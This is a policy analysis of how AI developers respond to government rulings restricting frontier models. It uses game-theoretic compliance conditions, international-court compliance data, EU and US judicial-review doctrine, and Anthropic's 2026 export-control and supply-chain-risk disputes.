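Anthropic also had no hearing and no set procedure for contesting the order. It could apply for a licence, but applying would not challenge the finding that it needed one. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

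Developers couldn't rely on the decision to last, either. When Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5, he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the government's conduct as recurring flip-flopping. Commerce had acted against Anthropic while White House offices approached OpenAI, so it was unclear which authority competitors should watch. Developers also had less reason to expect equal treatment because of the government's dispute with Anthropic.

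The government has a partial defence. If officials believed that attackers might soon use the weakness, they couldn't wait for a new procedure, and publishing the details would have helped the attackers. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) blames the lack of a standard evaluation process and proportionate remedies for leaving the government with blunt tools. But the government could have published the level of ability that concerned it. Mayer Brown points to an existing holding category in the export rules that Commerce could have used to publish technical parameters for every developer.

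### Which releases would reveal a common practice

The most informative case would be a developer whose model matches Mythos 5's hacking ability and who, without any request from the government, still releases it first to a small group of users. SpaceXAI's first model at that level would be a good test because the company released Grok 4.5 so freely. If it restricted the stronger model and cited the treatment of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, that would be evidence of a focal point. If it released the model to everyone and the government did nothing, the June events would look like two separate interventions.

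A broad release followed by another is-informed letter would be harder to interpret. It would show that the government was applying a line fairly consistently, but other developers who later held back could be doing so only out of fear.

Meta's release of Muse Spark 1.3 is slight evidence that not every new model in the industry begins with a restricted launch. The model became available on 2 September through Meta's coding product and developer interface, and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company had "not yet had to pause" any work over safety (Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026)). But without a comparison of Muse Spark 1.3's hacking ability with Mythos 5's, we can't tell from the release whether Meta would hold back a model that exceeded the threshold.

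OpenAI's Astra is a poor test for a different reason. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level under its own safety framework, so it would have had grounds for caution even if Commerce had never written to Anthropic.

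## When developers accept a ruling they dispute

In June, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with an order that it insisted was a mistake. Another developer might comply but ask a court to overturn the ruling. It might also decide not to contest the ruling, because a lawsuit would be slow or would annoy officials it has to deal with again.

Outsiders can see whether a developer has withdrawn a model or sued, but they usually have to guess whether it agrees with the ruling. De Mooy suspects that AI companies went along with the American reviews in the summer of 2026 because they expected resistance to hurt them more than compliance would. If so, their cooperation is not evidence that they thought the reviews were justified.

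Competitors care mainly about whether a developer complies. A developer that complies reluctantly coordinates with its rivals as well as a willing one does, as long as the rivals expect it to keep complying. But a developer that disagrees with the ruling has more reason to read it narrowly or to stop complying when the pressure eases.

### A condition for compliance

Let c be the cost of complying, which is mostly lost sales. Let π be the chance that the authority enforces the ruling against a developer that defies it, and F the penalty. Let B be the value to the developer of keeping a common threshold with its rivals, which it would lose by defying the ruling. The developer complies when

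c ≤ πF + B.

Suppose c = 5, π = 0.5 and F = 4, so the expected penalty is 2. If B = 4, the right-hand side is 6 and the developer complies. If B = 1, the right-hand side is 3 and it releases its model.

B might fall from 4 to 1 if the ruling doesn't bind the developer's rivals, because there would then be hardly any common threshold to preserve. The authority could compensate with penalties, but it would have to double the fine to 8, or make enforcement certain, to reach even 5. Extending the ruling to the rivals would do more than either change.

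The developer may not know whether its rivals will comply. If q is the probability that they will, B is worth 4q + 1(1 − q) on average. The developer needs this to be at least 3, so q must be at least two-thirds.

Disagreement affects the decision through c. A developer that agrees its model is dangerous expects to avoid a possible disaster by holding it back, which offsets some of the lost sales. If it values that benefit at 2.5, its net cost is 2.5, and it complies even when B = 1. A developer that thinks the authority is wrong expects no such benefit, so it needs a stronger incentive from penalties or rivals' conduct to comply.

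### How a court without force can settle a dispute

If nobody will enforce a ruling, the condition becomes c ≤ B. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears legal disputes between states, comes close to this situation. The UN Charter allows the Security Council to enforce the court's judgments, but the Council has never done so.

States often comply anyway, and *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (Ginsburg and McAdams, 2004) explains this as coordination. The argument starts with two states that claim the same territory. If a war would hurt each state more than losing the land, they are in the hawk-dove game again.

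States that face such disputes repeatedly tend to develop conventions, such as deferring to whichever state possessed the territory first. But a convention can't cover every case. Two states may disagree about what counts as possession, such as whether planting a flag is enough, or about who arrived first. Each may then insist on its claim because it expects the other to yield.

A tribunal's ruling creates a focal point when the convention is unclear and works as a signal when the facts are unclear. In the second case, the tribunal has examined the evidence, so a state that trusts its accuracy will change its mind about who arrived first and then apply the convention it already accepted.

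A tribunal may be able to settle which convention people follow just by publicizing its ruling, since even a coin toss could create a focal point. To settle a question of fact, such as who arrived first, it needs to be competent and unbiased. AI disputes involve both conventions and facts. An authority could simply announce whether to judge the bare model or the product with its safeguards, and that could settle the matter. But a developer with better data on how often its model passes a test will ignore an authority that seems uninformed.

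Ginsburg and McAdams trace modern international arbitration back to 1872, when arbitrators ruled that Britain owed the United States $15.5 million for damage by a British-built Confederate ship. Britain paid, although the arbitrators couldn't force it to. About a century later, a judgment by the International Court of Justice helped Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands divide the North Sea continental shelf so that they could start extracting gas and minerals. All three had something to gain from settling the boundary, wherever it was drawn.

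### How often states comply

According to Webb's *Patience and Perseverance*, the ICJ's president said in 2018 that compliance was "nearly total", apart from some delays. Ginsburg and McAdams compiled a case-by-case record that shows less compliance. Posner and Yoo (2005) used that record in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* to compare three ways in which disputes reached the court between 1947 and 2003.

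| How the dispute reached the court | Complied | Did not comply | Not rated | Compliance among rated disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both states agreed to submit it | 12 | 2 | 1 | 86% |
| A clause in a treaty | 9 | 6 | 32 | 60% |
| Both states had accepted the court's "compulsory" jurisdiction in advance | 4 | 6 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 25 | 14 | 53 | 64% |

More than half of the disputes have no rating, so the overall rate of 64% is very uncertain. Some of the unrated judgments may not have required anyone to do anything.

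States have a much better record in disputes over territory, rivers and seas. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues*, a table on the political scientist Paul Hensel's website, covers 29 decisions by the ICJ and its predecessor up to May 2007. Both sides complied with 25 of them, and with three more after returning to the court; the one exception concerned a dam project. These results fit the theory well, because an agreed border is usually useful to both neighbours.

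States have defied the court when they cared more about the issue than about a settlement. The United States ignored a 1986 judgment against its support for rebels in Nicaragua. Small countries have also defied the court, as Iceland did in a dispute over fishing. Jones (2014) examined later cases in *Why Comply* and named four influences on compliance: external political pressure, domestic political pressure, the content of the judgment, and a state's need for a definitive solution. The last is close to B in the compliance condition.

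Estimates of compliance also depend on how much delay and evasion a researcher will tolerate. Llamzon (2008) concluded in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* that almost all of these decisions achieved substantial, if imperfect, compliance. Albania refused to pay Britain the damages the court awarded after a 1949 judgment, and the two countries settled only in 1992. A much shorter delay would defeat a ruling on an AI model, since competitors can overtake a leading model within months.

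Compliance may also be getting worse. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2026) warn in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* that it is under growing pressure as states bring cases about wars such as those in Gaza and Ukraine.

Figures for arbitration, in which the parties choose their own judges for one dispute, have similar gaps. One historical collection lists 467 arbitrations between states and records compliance in 206 of the 220 cases for which it has information, or 94%. If the losers defied every ruling for which information is missing, the rate would be 44%. For modern international arbitration, *Complying in the Shadow of the Award* (Rogers, Drahozal and colleagues, 2025) traces the popular figure of 90% voluntary compliance to "armchair empiricism" rather than rigorous testing.

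### The problem of which cases reach a court

States that agree to submit a dispute usually already want it settled. Their 86% compliance rate may therefore reflect that willingness rather than the court's influence on their behaviour.

Selection can also give a strong court a lower compliance rate than a weak one. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, 80 are easy and 20 are hard. Under a weak court, all 100 go to judgment and the losers comply only in the easy ones, a rate of 80%. Under a strong court, states settle the 80 easy disputes before judgment because they can predict the result, and the losers comply with 12 of the 20 hard judgments. The strong court's compliance rate is only 60%, even though 92 of the 100 disputes end as the law requires.

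Posner and Yoo acknowledge this problem but argue that states do better with "dependent" tribunals, whose judges the disputing states appoint for one case. These judges want the states to use them again, so they look for an outcome that both sides prefer to continued conflict. Independent judges, with fixed terms and jurisdiction that states can't easily escape, may instead pursue moral ideals or the interests of outsiders. Their rulings may then fail the compliance condition by requiring the loser to give up more than a settlement is worth to it.

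The ICJ figures fit this argument. The gap between 12 of 14 and 4 of 10 is unlikely to be due to chance alone (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.03), but states may have submitted their easier disputes by agreement. Llamzon also found that how the ICJ got jurisdiction predicted compliance poorly.

Posner and Yoo's comparison of trade tribunals avoids some of these problems because the subject of the disputes stayed roughly the same. Until 1995, a losing state could block a ruling under the old trade agreement, GATT. The World Trade Organization (WTO) then replaced this system with something closer to an independent court. Losing states complied fully in 54% of 68 GATT cases and 73% of 41 WTO cases, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The comparison therefore doesn't support the idea that independence reduces compliance, though it doesn't show an increase either.

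They also cite the tribunal that Iran and the United States set up after the 1979 hostage crisis. It has resolved nearly all of its about 3,900 claims, and compliance has generally been full. But the United States had moved part of Iran's frozen assets into a foreign bank account to pay awards, which is a strong form of enforcement. That account probably contributed at least as much to the tribunal's record as the way the states chose the judges.

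Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, reply that nobody serious claims independence alone makes a court effective. They point out that three of the most independent courts in Posner and Yoo's comparison, the two main European courts and the WTO's appeal body, also scored highest on effectiveness. Posner and Yoo attribute the European results to Europe's unusual political and economic unity.

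Helfer and Slaughter also list fifteen tribunals that the comparison left out, all independent by Posner and Yoo's own scale. States keep creating such courts and using them more. By one count, more than 80% of the cases that international tribunals heard up to 2002 came in the last thirteen years of that period. This growth is good evidence that states see some benefit in independent courts, but weaker evidence that losers obey them, because caseloads also rise when more states join or more states break the rules.

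Helfer and Slaughter argue that states accept courts that can rule against them because doing so makes their promises more credible. States then limit the court in subtler ways, such as through appointments, which Helfer and Slaughter call "constrained independence". Ginsburg, in *Bounded Discretion in International Judicial Lawmaking*, similarly argues that states can overrule or discipline a court that strays too far, though powerful states can do so more easily. He adds that independent courts help clarify the law as well as settle disputes. An ICJ judgment formally binds only the states in the case, but the court cited its own earlier decisions in 26% of cases between 1948 and 2002.

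AI rulings need this wider effect so that competitors can learn from a ruling on someone else's model. Dependence also suits AI poorly because the public isn't a party to the dispute. When two states divide a seabed, they bear most of the consequences themselves. But developers that chose their own arbiter might pick one who let them both release dangerous models, and their full compliance with the ruling wouldn't protect the public.

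### Does fair treatment make people obey?

The compliance condition leaves out any sense of duty to obey. Research on procedural justice suggests that people can care about how fairly an authority reaches and carries out its decisions, even when a decision goes against them.

The best-known study is psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents and spoke to 804 of them again about a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws (against speeding and littering, for example), how likely they thought they were to be caught, and whether they felt obliged to obey. People who considered the authorities legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after he allowed for their fear of punishment. Their views of legitimacy depended more on whether the police and courts had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they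 wanted.

Tyler relied on people's own reports of their behaviour. Law-abiding people may also be more inclined to think well of the police, or may give the police fewer reasons to treat them badly. An experiment can deal with this second problem by randomly varying how people are treated.

In a trial in Queensland, Australia, police ran some roadside breath tests as usual and others with a script that explained the purpose of the test and invited drivers' views. Among the small minority of drivers who returned a questionnaire, those who heard the script thought better of the police. When researchers tried a similar approach in Scotland, drivers became less satisfied with the officers. In a 2017 review, Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded that researchers had found many associations between perceived fairness and obedience, but had not established that fair treatment by officials causes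 people to obey the law.

If there is such an effect, we can add it to the condition as L, the value a developer places on obeying an authority it considers fair:

c ≤ πF + B + L.

In the example where the developer defied the ruling, with B = 1, L would have to be at least 2 to change its decision. Nobody seems to have measured L for an AI developer.

### Companies are not drivers

There is less research on companies. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite studied managers of Australian nursing homes in the 1990s and found only limited evidence that those who felt fairly treated by inspectors complied better afterwards. Nursing homes are also very different from a company with billions of dollars at stake in one release.

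L is probably smaller for a company, relative to what is at stake. A driver who obeys the speed limit out of duty loses a few minutes, while an executive who feels the same duty has to explain lost sales to a board and investors, and will take legal advice before deciding. However, a few people make the final decision at most AI companies, and their staff may also push them to respect a ruling that looks fair.

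Fair procedures could matter to companies even if their executives had no feelings about fairness. If an authority visibly treats every developer alike, each has more reason to expect its rivals to comply, which raises B.

### Safeguards for AI rulings

In August 2026, De Mooy proposed five questions for judging the secret American framework. They are a useful checklist for AI rulings in general, though different kinds of evidence support her answers.

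| De Mooy's question | What she proposes | Support for the idea that it improves compliance |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Published categories of capability and a stated standard of evidence | Game theory and small experiments on focal points |
| How long can a review last? | A maximum period, then release unless the government invokes a legal power | Argument only |
| Who gets early access? | Published criteria for choosing organisations | Argument only |
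| What can a developer do about a wrong ruling? | Written reasons, a way out of the restriction and an appeal to another government authority | Surveys and mixed experiments on individuals, with little on companies |
| What will the public learn? | Yearly statistics, reports to Congress and prompt notice of restrictions | Game theory of common knowledge |

De Mooy defends these proposals mainly by pointing out that companies in other regulated industries, such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, already have similar rights. That is a reasonable argument that the proposals are fair, but it doesn't show that the rights make companies more likely to comply.

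**Equal treatment.** Whether the authority applies the same threshold to every competitor has the largest effect in the worked example, but none of the five questions covers it directly. International practice gives some support for equal treatment. According to Posner and Yoo, states that accept the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction always require reciprocity, so another state can sue them only if it has accepted the same kind of claim. An AI authority could offer developers similar reassurance by testing all models of comparable ability under the same conditions and publishing which ones it had ruled on. The American framework reportedly excludes open models, so it would not treat all competitors equally.

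Officials also need to grant early access even-handedly. Roughly 100 organisations had early access under the American process, according to De Mooy. If a developer suspects that officials use the list of organisations to favour a rival's customers, it will expect to lose more by complying.

**Stated reasons.** A useful explanation of a ruling would name the test, the result, the threshold and whether the safeguards were switched on. The developer could then look for mistakes, and competitors could estimate how the authority would rule on their own models. De Mooy would let the government remove sensitive details only where national security requires it. The evidence on individuals suggests that an explanation might make a losing developer more willing to accept the ruling. Competitors need the information whether or not it has that effect.

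**Technical competence.** An authority that rules on facts has to persuade developers that it measured those facts properly. This follows from Ginsburg and McAdams's account of signals, but there is little direct evidence for it. In McAdams and Nadler's experiment, leaders chosen for winning a quiz did hardly better than leaders chosen at random, but the game had no disputed facts for a leader's knowledge to settle. An AI authority could demonstrate its competence by publishing its error rates or letting a second laboratory repeat its tests. De Mooy reports that the US administration told its testing body, CAISI, to stop issuing public reports on models.

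A firm time limit on reviews can get a developer to comply without a larger penalty. Suppose a developer loses 1 unit for each week of delay, and the right-hand side of its compliance condition is 6. It will comply with a four-week review. But if it thinks the review is equally likely to take four weeks or twelve, its expected loss is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 8, and it will refuse.

De Mooy wants developers to be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless the government states a legal basis for continuing. This would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. But an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through, and a developer could use up the review period by answering questions slowly. Starting the period only when the developer has handed over everything the authority needs would address the slow answers. If the authority was short of staff, it could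 allow a limited release with monitoring while it finished its work.

**A way back to release.** De Mooy would require each review to end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. A restriction should also come with terms for ending it, such as a safeguard that blocks a known attack at a stated rate. The developer could then estimate the cost of complying and would have a reason to pay for the safeguard. In June, Anthropic had to negotiate to find out those terms.

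## How developers challenge a ruling

A developer that thinks a ruling is wrong can send the authority new evidence, ask for a reassessment, go to court, lobby for a different law or leave the market. Each option usually costs more than the one before it, so developers have reason to try the earlier ones first.

Producing new evidence takes staff time and perhaps another round of tests. New evidence helped Anthropic in June, when government researchers examined its new filter and Commerce withdrew the export controls within three weeks. Formally requesting a reassessment also takes little effort, but the developer may have to wait before doing so. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the wait is six months after a designation. Lobbying for a new law can take years, but the law would also cover the developer's later models.

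A developer that withdraws gives up all its revenue from that market or customer, and withdrawing may not end the dispute. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The company had an agreement worth up to $200 million but repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The department instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred contractors from using its products in work for the department, and Anthropic then sued.

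### When a lawsuit is worth bringing

Let p be the developer's chance of winning, V the value still at stake when judgment comes, and K the cost of suing, including legal fees and any damage to its relations with officials. Suing is worthwhile when

p × V > K.

Suppose a restriction costs a developer $10 million a month, and competitors will make its model obsolete after 12 months. If the court rules after eight months, four months of sales are left, so V is $40 million. With a 30% chance of winning, the developer expects to gain $12 million and should sue if K is less than that. If the court rules after 24 months, V is zero, and suing isn't worth the expense even if the developer is certain to win.

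Compensation for lost sales would change this result, but developers may not be able to get it. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, treated the company's financial losses as irreparable because Anthropic could not recover them even if it won.

A developer can improve its prospects by contesting the rule instead of one model's classification. If the rule would cost it $10 million a month for five years, winning after 24 months could still save it $360 million. Even a 10% chance of winning is worth $36 million. Competitors would benefit too, so each has a reason to let another developer pay for the lawsuit. They can help more cheaply by filing supporting briefs, as trade associations did for Anthropic.

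The other option is to ask for interim relief, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. If a judge suspended the restriction after one month, the developer would keep 11 months of sales, worth $110 million. A 20% chance of getting that order is worth $22 million. For a model with such a short commercial life, the interim decision matters more than the final judgment.

### Suing the European Commission

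A company can ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision addressed to it, and has about two months to file. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

EU judges review the Commission's complex technical assessments without repeating them. They check whether the evidence was accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion, and whether the Commission made a manifest error. They can also check whether it considered the relevant evidence and gave adequate reasons.

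In a hypothetical case, Northlight's model Heron completes a simulated network attack in three of ten runs, and experts disagree about whether this indicates systemic risk. The court could correct the Commission if it had miscounted Heron's training compute. On the disputed risk, the court would probably accept the Commission's view if the Commission had considered the main objections and explained its conclusion. Northlight would have a better chance if the Commission had ignored one of its tests. The AI Act gives the court more freedom over fines, which it can cancel, reduce or increase.

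Filing a case doesn't suspend the decision. To have a court suspend it, Northlight would have to show that it had an arguable case, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before judgment, and that its interests outweighed the public's. Financial loss usually doesn't count as such harm in the EU unless it threatens the company's survival or couldn't be compensated later.

### Threshold cases against online platforms

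The Commission has not announced any AI Act designation that a developer could contest, but companies have challenged decisions under two other EU laws with numerical thresholds. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses use to reach their customers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra safety duties on the largest online platforms.

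| Company and law | Threshold or calculation | Main argument | Result in the General Court | Time to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, DMA | A company value of €75 billion, and a service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year | Its value came mainly from China, and TikTok was challenging established platforms | Lost in July 2024 | 8 months |
| Zalando, DSA | 45 million monthly users | Only customers exposed to outside sellers' information should count | Lost in September 2025 | 26 months |
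| Amazon, DSA | 45 million monthly users | Online shops don't pose systemic risks, and the rule violates fundamental rights | Lost in November 2025 | 28 months |
| Meta and TikTok, DSA | User numbers that help determine an annual supervisory fee | The Commission set the fee by an unlawful method | Won in September 2025 | About 19 months |

ByteDance got a faster judgment because the court granted its request for an expedited procedure. It then appealed to the Court of Justice. Zalando and Amazon said they would appeal.

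Zalando's case shows why a developer needs good records. The online fashion retailer had reported about 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 31 million counted. It couldn't identify which customers had seen outside sellers' information, so the court let the Commission count all of them. An AI developer could lose the same way if it claimed that a model was under a threshold but hadn't kept the test data to prove it.

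Meta and TikTok won on procedure. The court held that the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in a delegated act, a separate kind of EU legal act, rather than in the fee decisions. It annulled those decisions but kept their effects in place for up to 12 months to give the Commission time to correct the mistake, so the companies did not get an immediate refund.

Several services avoided designation much sooner by rebutting the DMA's presumption that a service meeting its numerical thresholds is an important gateway. The Commission accepted the rebuttals for Google's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser in September 2023, about two months after the companies notified it that these services met the thresholds. Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service avoided designation after a five-month investigation.

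Seven services thus avoided designation without a lawsuit, while the three companies that contested their designations in the General Court all lost. This comparison overstates the advantage of rebuttal, because companies with strong arguments may have persuaded the Commission and never needed to sue. It is still good evidence that a developer should put its best case to the Commission before suing.

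The cases only partly support the prediction that companies will prefer to challenge rules rather than their own classifications. Amazon challenged the threshold, and Meta and TikTok challenged a method that would affect their fees every year. ByteDance and Zalando contested their own classifications, but a social network or shop can earn money for many years, so a judgment after two years is still valuable to them. An AI developer would have less reason to bring a similar case about one model, unless the judgment would also affect later models.

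Interim relief did little for the platforms either. The General Court's president refused to suspend ByteDance's designation because the company hadn't shown urgency. He suspended Amazon's duty to publish an archive of its advertisements in September 2023, but six months later the vice-president of the Court of Justice lifted that suspension, finding that the public interest in the law's aims outweighed Amazon's commercial interest.

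### Grounds for review in the United States

American courts review most federal agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicted its evidence. The challenger has to persuade the court, and courts usually defer to agencies on technical judgements.

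Courts defer less to agencies on what a law means than on technical evidence. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. If Congress passed a law covering models with "advanced cyber capabilities", a court would decide for itself what that phrase meant. It would probably still defer to the agency's interpretation of an ambiguous test result.

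Export controls are largely exempt from this kind of review. The Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4821) excludes functions under that law from the Administrative Procedure Act's main rules on rulemaking and judicial review. A developer that received another is-informed letter therefore could not rely on the usual claim that the decision was arbitrary. It could still argue that the government had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its statutory powers, but these claims are generally harder to win. The exemption makes export controls attractive to officials who want to act quickly, but developers have a harder time getting a judge to examine the technical evidence.

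Voluntary arrangements such as Executive Order 14409 are hard to challenge because officially there is no permit requirement for a judge to overturn. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory licensing scheme without a statute behind it, and that the order invokes no statute. A developer might have a case if it could prove that officials had coerced it into participating, but private requests and hints leave little evidence.

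The major-questions doctrine would also help a developer challenge mandatory rules. It requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before deciding matters of great economic or political importance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could require approval for AI models. That seems right for a general licensing system. But Commerce could try to defend an order about a single model as an ordinary use of its existing export powers, although those powers may not extend to remote access.

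A developer could also argue that a restriction on its model violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a licensing requirement for his encryption software on this ground. A district court agreed that software could be protected speech, but Mark and Scher note that the appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

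Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which are closer to machine instructions. They also expect courts to allow an approval system for releasing models if it has adequate procedural safeguards. A ban on publishing AI research would face a much stricter test, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Developers therefore have a better chance of using the First Amendment against restrictions on scientific papers than against a ruling that delays a commercial product.

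### Two courts and one supply-chain dispute

Anthropic's lawsuits against the Defense Department show how judges treat national-security decisions about a particular AI company, although the dispute was not about a capability threshold. The department objected to Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude and said it could not trust the company to supply a reliable model.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a ban on defence contractors doing business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court, and filed both cases on 9 March.

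In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures after 17 days. On 27 August, she ruled that they were unlawful. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The department had first warned that Anthropic might switch off Claude during a military operation, then cited the risk of sabotaged updates instead. The day after the designation became final, the official who had written the memorandum emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

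The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the second designation, upholding Hegseth's decision by two votes to one on 25 September. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a national-security risk. It reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training, so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system that relied on Claude might not work as expected.

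| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the statute cover? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "manipulate" it |
| Does the designation require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the department act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic need a chance to respond beforehand? | Yes, because the government had shown no urgency | No, because the department needed to act quickly |

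The courts disagreed about motive because they applied different statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile intent, but held that the statute before it did not require hostile intent. On the other two constitutional questions, the courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same events. Even a well-advised developer would have struggled to estimate p before these judgments.

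Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive because it appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that a broader reading would let the government label any contractor a security threat for enforcing a lawful restriction. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. The majority still read the word broadly, which shows that *Loper Bright* doesn't always help companies, since judges who interpret a statute for themselves can still agree with the government.

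On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to cover almost every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

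Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, notes that rehearing petitions are usually unlikely to succeed, but thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances.

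The government also planned to appeal the California judgment, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. National Law Review's later *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further developments in the California case since Lin's permanent injunction. That injunction therefore still blocked one designation, while the FASCSA designation remained in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for Anthropic's customers.

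### What Anthropic gained by suing

Anthropic easily met the condition for suing. It told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If $2 billion was still at stake when judgment came and the lawsuit cost $50 million, including harm to its relations with the government, Anthropic would have needed only a 2.5% chance of winning to break even. The measures also threatened a large part of its business, not just one model that competitors would soon overtake.

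The early injunction probably helped Anthropic more than the final judgment in California. It protected the company for five months, while its federal contracts continued. In Washington, the department had ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, but the court took 200 days to rule, even on an expedited schedule. By then, much of the harm Anthropic wanted to prevent had probably happened.

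The lawsuits also clarified what the government had prohibited. Under questioning in California, the Justice Department said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Defense Department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. This prohibition was narrower than the one Hegseth had announced on social media. A developer that sues over a vague capability ruling could similarly force the authority to explain it, which would help competitors even if the developer lost.

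Anthropic kept cooperating with the government while suing it, and officials were discussing the use of its Mythos model in several sensitive areas. But smaller developers may have less to offer, and trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

A lawsuit would have helped Anthropic less in June than in March, so negotiation and new evidence were probably the better choice. If Anthropic had sued on the day of the export-control order and got an injunction as quickly as it did in March, the injunction would have come on 29 June, one day before Commerce withdrew the controls. Anthropic would also have faced the exemption for export controls, and a judge might have hesitated to put a model back online before anyone had tested its safeguards.

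Such a case might have continued even after Commerce withdrew the order. In the supply-chain dispute, Lin held that the government could not avoid an injunction by voluntarily stopping its conduct unless it was "absolutely clear" that the conduct would not recur. Commerce had reserved the right to reimpose its controls, so Anthropic could have made a similar argument.

### How judges decide whether to suspend a ruling

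American judges consider four things before they suspend a ruling: whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm, whether a suspension would harm others, and what the public interest requires. When the government is the opponent, judges treat the last two as one question.

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to stay (suspend) the designation, without deciding who was likely to win. It accepted that Anthropic had raised substantial arguments and would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But it found interference in the military's choice of AI supplier during a war more serious than "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

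Suppose w is the chance that the developer will eventually win, D is its loss if a wrong ruling stays in force, and H is the harm to the public if the court suspends a correct one. A stay has the lower expected cost when

w × D > (1 − w) × H.

If w = 0.6, D = 1 and H = 5, the expected harm is 0.6 from leaving the ruling in force and 2 from suspending it, so the judge should refuse the stay even though the developer will probably win. A government that claims a model could cause a catastrophe is in effect claiming that H is very large. Judges therefore need some evidence for that claim, because otherwise the government could defeat every request for a stay just by describing a terrible outcome.

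Anthropic also had trouble proving the size of its loss. Amodei had publicly assured customers that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of them, and the D.C. Circuit quoted this against the company. Other developers will face the same conflict, because they will want to reassure customers and investors while telling a judge that a ruling is doing serious damage.

### What happens to the common threshold in the meantime

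Competitors also need to know what the court has decided, because a lawsuit can weaken a common threshold before any judgment. In the assurance game, a developer holds back only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will too. Suppose the rival is 90% likely to hold back while a ruling is in force, but will release its model if a court suspends the ruling. If there is a 30% chance that the court suspends it, the chance that the rival holds back is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. That is below two-thirds, so the first developer will release its own model if it has to decide before the court does.

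| Court's decision | What developers can expect | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
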